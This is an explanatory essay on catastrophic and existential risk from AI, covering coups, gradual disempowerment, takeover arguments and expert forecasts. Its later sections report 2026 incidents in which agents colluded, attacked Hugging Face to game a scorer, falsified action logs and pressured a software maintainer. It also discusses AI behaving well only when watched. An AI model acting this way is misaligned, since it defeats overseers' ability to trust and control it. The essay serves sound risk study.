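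| | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of catastrophe if rapid | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Ben | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Carla | 60% | 10% | 6% |

The median overall chance is Anna's 4%. But the median chance of rapid progress is Ben's 20%, and the median chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid is Carla's 10%. Multiplying these last two medians gives 2%, which nobody in the group believes. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying each person's own answers before taking the median.

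### Cyberattacks and failing infrastructure

People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. If AI progress is slow, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If it is rapid, the figures are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in 2031. Many panellists expected deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages.

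These forecasts are cautious. If cybercrime losses kept growing as fast as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $86 billion in 2031, which is more than the median forecast even for rapid progress. Still, losses of $70 billion would equal about 0.2% of the US economy. Cybercrime on that scale would ruin many people but would not threaten civilisation. Threatening civilisation would take attacks that stop power, water or payments for a long time.

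When infrastructure fails, people can easily blame the wrong cause. In July 2024, about 8.5 million computers running Microsoft Windows crashed around the world, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Many people first suspected a cyberattack, but the cause was a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike.

AI could make causes even harder to identify. If it helps people find software flaws faster, organisations will have to rush to fix them, and hurried fixes can break things. If such a fix shut down a hospital network and killed 50 people, forecasters would have to decide whether AI had "driven" the event. Saying yes would make AI look more dangerous, though the same fixes might have prevented a worse attack.

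### How a small group could seize power

Lasting authoritarian rule could begin with a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Their argument can be put in four premises:

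1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs many people's cooperation, and those people can refuse.
2. AI will be able to do those people's work.
3. A small group could make the AI obey it alone.
4. Nobody else will be able to stop that group.

Soldiers can help stop a coup by refusing orders, but robots under the plotters' control would carry them out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

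AI could come to serve a few people in several ways. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems. Forethought suggests that military robots with such loyalties could pass security tests and later help in a coup. Senior people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until a coup was possible.

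A coup doesn't need a whole army, so AI could make one easier even if armies consist of human beings for a long time. Today's robots are slow at household tasks such as loading a dishwasher, and are no use for holding a capital city. But if AI takes over planning, surveillance and communications, the plotters need to win over fewer people, which leaves fewer who could refuse or warn others.

The argument is weaker where rivals have AI of similar strength. A company that tried to seize power would face other companies and governments whose systems could help detect the plot and resist it. This protection would fail if one company's AI sped up its own research enough to leave the others behind. It would also do little to stop a president who already commands the army and can decide whose AI it buys.

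Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. However, during a constitutional crisis people disagree about which orders are legal, and an AI system that settled the question would itself hold great power. A leader who replaced his staff with AI would also depend on it entirely, and a misaligned AI could take power from him.

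Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside groups. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But sharing powerful models also gives more people the means to attack infrastructure.

Democracies can also decay without a coup, when elected leaders gradually weaken the courts, the press and the opposition. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries on their democracy, classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how many it will classify that way in 2040, and the median forecaster in both groups expected the number to stay about the same. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance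 of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Four would mean that two of the other eight had become authoritarian. Experts with higher forecasts argued that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

These are forecasts of how many countries will be authoritarian in a single year. Authoritarian countries can become democracies again, as Spain and Portugal did in the 1970s, but that would be much harder if AI did the work of soldiers and police.

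### How people could lose control by degrees

People could also lose control of their future without a coup or any plot by AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that they could hand it over through many decisions that each seem sensible:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
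2. AI will replace much of that work and thought.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to take humans out of decisions.
4. Institutions that need people less will do less of what people want.
5. Failures in one institution will spread to the others instead of being a problem that the others correct.
6. People will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and won't be able to reverse this.

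The economy depends on ordinary people as both consumers and workers. In the US, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, that income would go to the owners of AI, and businesses would have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

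Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that gets its revenue from AI to one that gets it from oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. In culture, beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. Beliefs that spread among AI systems would not have this limit.

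Some people predict that competition will push humans to give up control to AI. A firm whose managers review every decision will lose business to one that lets AI act in seconds. A country that keeps humans in command of its defences may fear a neighbour that doesn't. Each might prefer that everyone kept humans in charge, but would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, leaving people dependent for their living on a government that no longer depends on them. They call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and this could end in extinction.

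Pensioners are a problem for this argument. Most do no paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway is a problem for it too, because it was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when income no longer comes from work. But neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone, because pensioners rely on workers who have power of their own, and Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and civil service.

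Many economists also think that situation is distant. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 55% of American adults to have a job or be looking for one in 2050, even if AI progress is rapid. If they are right, workers will keep much of their bargaining power for at least another generation.

Another objection is that AI systems that do what their users want would warn people about the danger and help them avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the problem would remain even if every system followed its instructions, because a firm that told its AI to slow down would still lose business. So obedient AI isn't enough, but it could help rivals negotiate limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

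*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Millions of people who had lost their jobs could still vote, and they might well interrupt it. Governments can also step in, as the US did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034.

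Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments against such limits, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Yet many governments eventually restricted tobacco. It is convincing that competition will lead people to delegate more and more to AI, but the claim that they could never reverse this needs more support, because angry citizens can usually strike, protest or revolt. That claim becomes plausible mainly if AI also replaces soldiers and police, which would make a coup hard to reverse too.

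### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued in public over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a disputed report said that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

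Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Mills reported that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with him. All of these men sell competing products, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier, so each had a commercial reason to present himself as the defender of human control.

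None of them argued publicly for letting AI govern. Amodei would not hand over governing, but he thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to give AI more freedom in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, because it would save many lives. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he also saw a case for slowing or stopping some uses of AI, to limit job losses and how far AI can develop more powerful systems by itself.

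The line between giving AI a task and letting it govern is clear for a self-driving car, whose passenger still chooses where to go, but less clear in a ministry. An official might ask AI to summarise the evidence on a new drug, then to recommend a rule, then to draft it, and later to decide individual cases under it. Each of these is a task, and the minister still signs the rule. But if the ministry's staff can no longer judge the AI's work, the signature is a formality. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of handover, and a promise never to let AI govern would not prevent it.

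Amodei accepts part of their reasoning. He too worries that people will lose political influence once the economy no longer needs their work. His company is also an early case of delegation, since Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September. That figure doesn't measure who decides what to build. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this directly, by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

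## The argument that AI could cause human extinction

People who had lost control of their governments and companies might still live comfortably for centuries. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how every last person would die, including those on remote islands and in polar research stations. The general argument has three premises:

1. AI will become capable enough to kill everyone, or to help people do so.
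2. AI systems will act in a way that leads to everyone's death, or people will use them in such a way.
3. Nobody will stop this in time.

None of these is certain, so the argument supports only a probability of extinction. That probability depends on how the deaths would come about.

### Misaligned AI, misuse and war

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers of AI by cause. They distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI that may work as designed. They also describe systemic harms, such as the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and they treat accidents as worsening every other danger.

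Misaligned AI could cause human extinction by taking over the world, with everyone dying during the takeover or afterwards. This could happen without the AI hating anyone, just as humans have driven many species to extinction by clearing forests for farmland.

Engineered disease is the form of misuse most likely to threaten the whole species. Grey and Segerie warn that one person with AI might do what once took a team of experts. Few people want human extinction, but some groups have come close to wanting it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which expected an apocalypse and tried to hasten it, had money and trained scientists. Its attempts to use biological weapons failed, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

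If a war or an accident caused extinction, nobody would have intended it. An AI system might wrongly report a missile attack, or automated weapons might escalate a border clash faster than leaders could stop it.

These causes can combine. A misaligned AI could provoke a war to weaken the people who might resist it, for example.

### What would happen to people after a takeover

An AI takeover need not kill everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, there is about a 25% chance that every human dies within 300 years as a result. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he reached his figures.

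| How people might die | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| AI expands its industry until people can't live on Earth | 15% |
| The takeover itself, or failed attempts before it | 5% |
| AI actively aims to kill people | 4% |

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The overall expected death toll is therefore about half of the people now alive (25% + 0.75 × 35%), averaged over very different outcomes, including some in which almost nobody dies.

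The largest figure in the table depends on whether AI would spare people. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough. He gives about an 85% chance that AI would have some such motive, perhaps left over from its training, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail to save people. It might fail because the AI is in a hurry, is competing with other AI systems, or never acts on such a minor priority.

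A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that AI would care about humans even a little at 10–15% at most. The reader argued that training good enough to give AI real concern for humans would probably also have prevented the takeover. A reply to the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* is closer to Greenblatt's view, calling billions of deaths after a takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

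Nobody can test these guesses, but the distinction between takeover and extinction affects every figure in this debate. Someone who gives AI takeover a 10% chance, and accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction, should give extinction by this route a 2.5% chance.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Whether a takeover would happen at all is a separate dispute. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the case for it in unusual detail while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well has a reason to acquire money and computing power and to avoid being switched off. Unlike contamination from a damaged nuclear plant, an AI that sought power would try to spread and to outwit the people containing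 it.

He divides the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. His credence in each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the six credences together.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
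| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will, but looks attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
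| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The tasks in the first premise include scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith gives the second premise a probability of 80% rather than higher because companies might get what they want from collections of specialised tools that don't make their own plans.

He finds the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers train AI by rewarding good behaviour, without directly choosing or understanding the goals that produce it. But they only need AI that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and strong penalties during training for attempts to gain power might achieve that. A dangerous system could still look attractive because it hides its goals, because it is very profitable, or because a company fears a rival will deploy its own first.

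The fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and companies to have good reason to prevent a large one. He thinks people would more likely than not regain control even after a trillion-dollar failure, so he gives the fifth premise a probability of 40%.

The sixth premise is partly about values. Some people think that very intelligent AI would discover what is truly good and create a good future without human control, but Carlsmith doubts this. He accepts that sharing power with AI might one day be right, but wants humans to choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

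In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Readers can update the premises one at a time. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis and out-argued champion debaters, and AI agents carry out long plans, so someone might reasonably raise the first premise to 100%. That raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Companies already compete to sell such agents, which might justify raising the second premise to 100% as well, for a total of 9.9%.

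The third premise is harder to settle from progress since 2021. Doubling its probability to 80% would double Carlsmith's original overall estimate to 10.3%, and cutting it to 10% would reduce the estimate to 1.3%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

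His 5% is also not a probability of extinction. Multiplying his 5.4% for permanent disempowerment by Greenblatt's 25% gives a little over a 1% chance of extinction, but this is only a rough estimate because they define the loss of control slightly differently.

### Whether long arguments understate the risk

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky, whose own case for extinction follows below, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a cautious person never gives any premise more than 90%. Six premises at 90% each yield 53%. If each premise is split in two and the person gives every part 90%, the total drops to 28%, although nothing about the world has changed.

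When people judge a later premise, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones are true. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, developers have failed to control it and governments have failed to act on smaller warnings. Both failures make a further loss of control more likely than it seems today. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive.

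Carlsmith accepts all three points. He adds a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, and treats his figure as a lower bound. But he replies that with a short argument, it can be easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong, which makes the estimate too high. To check his result, he restates the case in three premises: people can build such AI (65%), safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these probabilities again gives about 5%.

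As Carlsmith partly acknowledges, this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Giving one group the short version and another the long one would show more clearly how much the number of premises matters.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome in their view, one that will happen unless something unusual prevents it.

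Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will eventually build superintelligence. Companies expect to profit from it, AI can speed up the research, and no law of physics forbids it.
2. Engineers grow AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in new situations.
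3. Training AI to succeed also trains it to want things. A chess program defends its queen and sets traps as if it wanted to win, because such behaviour wins games.
4. AI will end up wanting things its developers didn't choose. Evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, yet humans crave ice cream and crisps.
5. A superintelligence would defeat humanity, because it would think much faster, copy itself and invent weapons that humans cannot foresee.
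6. It would have little use for humans and would not keep them alive.

They add that people would get only one real attempt at making superintelligence safe. Engineers can test a space probe on Earth, but some defects appear only once it is too far away to repair. Similarly, an AI that is too weak to kill everyone may pass every test, and the methods that made it safe may fail on the first AI that is strong enough. They therefore want an international ban on developing superintelligence.

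Kraus doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI training. Developers can monitor training, pause it to run tests and change its course, and no one did this with evolution. He also finds no convincing reason to expect a sudden jump from AI that is safe to study to AI that can kill everyone. If capabilities rise gradually, each generation will be only a little more dangerous than one that people have already tested.

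Developers could also use AI to work out how to align its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. In mathematics, as of 2026, proof checkers let people confirm proofs they could never have found, but no such program exists for claims about an AI system's goals.

The philosopher William MacAskill takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, estimating it at 1–10%, but objects to the near certainty of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he considers the defence that present safety work is insufficient, not useless. He asks how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient when researchers might gain extra time and have nearly human-level AI to help them. He would rather pursue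 many partial safeguards at once, including ways to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. When Sable finishes training, it can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects AI when Sable launches cyberattacks and then a plague. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic in December 2025. Within a year, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but companies were testing their models for misbehaviour and the US government had already restricted access to two of them. This greater scrutiny makes an unnoticed takeover less likely, though it may not be enough to prevent one.

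### Power, goals and early warnings

Many sceptics start from the fact that intelligence is not the same as power. Carlsmith himself notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Kraus points out that every obstacle Sable overcomes is also an opportunity to stop it. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could screen their customers, and cheap AI systems could watch the expensive ones for signs of plotting. Inventing new weapons might need slow experiments, as testing new drugs does.

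Billions of other capable AI agents may exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and some of them could help resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another and exclude humans. Kraus replies that alignment needn't be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale.

Other critics doubt that AI will want power. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain its premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues more narrowly that advanced AI which only imitates people would probably not cause extinction. Most counterarguments involve some part of the system developing its own aims and taking control of the rest, and the paper argues that each version of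 this is implausible. Its conclusion is only partly reassuring, because developers now also train their leading models to succeed at tasks, and that kind of training worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

The reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes also argued that the book never shows why capable AI must want anything. When republishing the review, *Book Review*, the reviewer added a 2026 finding from Anthropic that might count against this argument. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time, compared with 3% when positive grades would lead to punishment instead. They were putting something ahead of accurate grading. But sparing someone punishment is very different from seeking power, and the models may have been copying how kind people behave in the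 texts they learned from.

Developers may also discover dangerous goals before they do much harm. Carlsmith expects ordinary tests to reveal many problems and minor disasters to alert governments. This works for visible faults. However, one condition listed in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is that some AI systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well whenever people are checking, for years, until it had a good chance of achieving its goals. Competition makes the problem worse if safer designs are less capable.

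### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The policy research organisation RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside what AI would want. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by considering nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

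Nuclear war did not meet the team's test for an extinction threat. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and they are too few to contaminate all farmland. Disease came closer, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that engineered disease could in principle be even deadlier, but AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

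Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable if someone secretly produced enough of them. The team considered this a true extinction threat but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

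The team concluded that, in every scenario, AI could cause extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept itself running after its human maintainers had died. They also concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

This conclusion most weakens the argument that war or an accident could cause extinction. Such events could kill billions and still leave survivors, although RAND's researchers note that a small, weakened population might not survive the next natural disaster. Misuse is harder to dismiss because a group of people can intend to cause extinction, but they would still have to hunt down isolated survivors while the society they depended on was collapsing.

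RAND's findings apply less to a scenario in which AI takes control first. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. RAND also looked only at deliberate killing, whereas Greenblatt thinks people would most likely die as a side effect of the AI's industrial activity.

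The Dutch example also has a gap, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded. AI would need an equivalent force on the ground, either robots or people who obeyed it. The reply therefore makes extinction more plausible only to someone who already thinks a takeover could succeed.

### The agent incidents of 2026

For years there was little evidence in this debate about what capable AI agents do without human guidance. In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which it had accidentally made impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

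Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI published two technical reports on the incident. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, also investigated it over six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could be scored as passing impossible tasks. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but joined it to help the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw,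 the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigation's published account, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. They analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that some of the attacking agents ran on. The newsletter Platformer reports that they told readers they could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

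The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can do serious things their developers never intended. It also supports Carlsmith's starting point, since agents with the modest goal of passing a test sought access and influence to achieve it. It counts against the hope that AI agents will keep one another in check. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon joined in.

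The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, and the attack faded within days as the leading agents' runs ended and they found little that helped them trick the scorer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes her as saying the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a path where AI first takes over the company that built it. Agents later broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, which the investigators did not examine.

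Her remark is about how far the agents got, not how likely a takeover is. The remaining steps may also be much harder than those the agents managed. To take over, they would have to keep running while people tried to shut them down, obtain their own computers and money, and defeat governments that knew about them, none of which was tested in the July incident.

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes its finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 122 attempts at a cybersecurity test. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* adds that these actions came from only 10 of the attempts, and that one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of them. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned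 incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who ran it. These efforts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. It had switched off the models' safety filters for the test, so the results don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

One possible excuse is that the agents mistook the real world for an exercise. Anthropic described four other incidents in which testers had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. This excuse fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because many of the agents there recognised that their actions were unethical and outside their instructions.

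## The probabilities experts and forecasters give

Researchers ask informed people to judge the chance of human extinction because there are too few incidents to calculate it from. In 2022, superforecasters and specialists debated the risk in a forecasting tournament. In 2023, thousands of AI researchers answered a survey, and a small group of sceptics and worried experts tried to resolve their disagreements. In 2026, AI safety leaders answered a short survey, and the LEAP panel forecast how likely catastrophes are. The table gives the median answers.

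| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI | None | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
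| 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| 11 sceptics | April–May 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years | 2100 | 0.12% |
| 11 concerned experts | April–May 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years | 2100 | 20% |
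| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |

The highest median is about 200 times the lowest, but the groups were not all forecasting the same event. If humans lived on in comfort but had no control over their future, that would count as a disaster in the surveys of AI researchers and safety leaders but not in the other three projects.

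### AI researchers in 2023

Grace and colleagues asked each researcher one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The mean answers were much higher than the medians, at 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4% in the order of the table, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of the researchers gave the outcome at least a 10% chance.

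The wording of the questions clearly affects these figures. The question about losing control drew the highest answers, even though AI can't be more likely to cause the outcome in that one way than to cause it at all.

All the researchers also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, on the assumption that it will exist.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
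| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

On average, the researchers thought a good outcome about twice as likely as a bad one, but 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad one. Most of them (64%) gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Even among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

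Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2019 survey, the median AI researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the overall figure, while those who had thought about them a lot had a median of 9%. The overall median is therefore not the result of worried researchers answering in greater numbers. The figures are less reassuring about expertise, because only about 10% of the researchers called the subject a particular interest of theirs, and many of the others may have been giving a first impression.

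The survey also asked about eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043. The median researcher gave every trait roughly even odds or better, except taking action to gain power. Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is arguably an early, limited example of it.

The researchers answered in October 2023, before most of the recent progress in reasoning, mathematics and independent work by AI agents. AI Impacts carried out another survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but it does not seem to have published them. Researchers in a newer survey would not necessarily be more pessimistic. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median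 was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the Institute published these medians for AI:

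| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the groups seem to agree fairly well about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These ratios are rough, because they combine medians from separate questions, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

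The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but much less likely to kill nearly everyone (0.074% versus 0.38%). Most nuclear wars would leave survivors in remote places, whereas a hostile AI might search for survivors and kill them.

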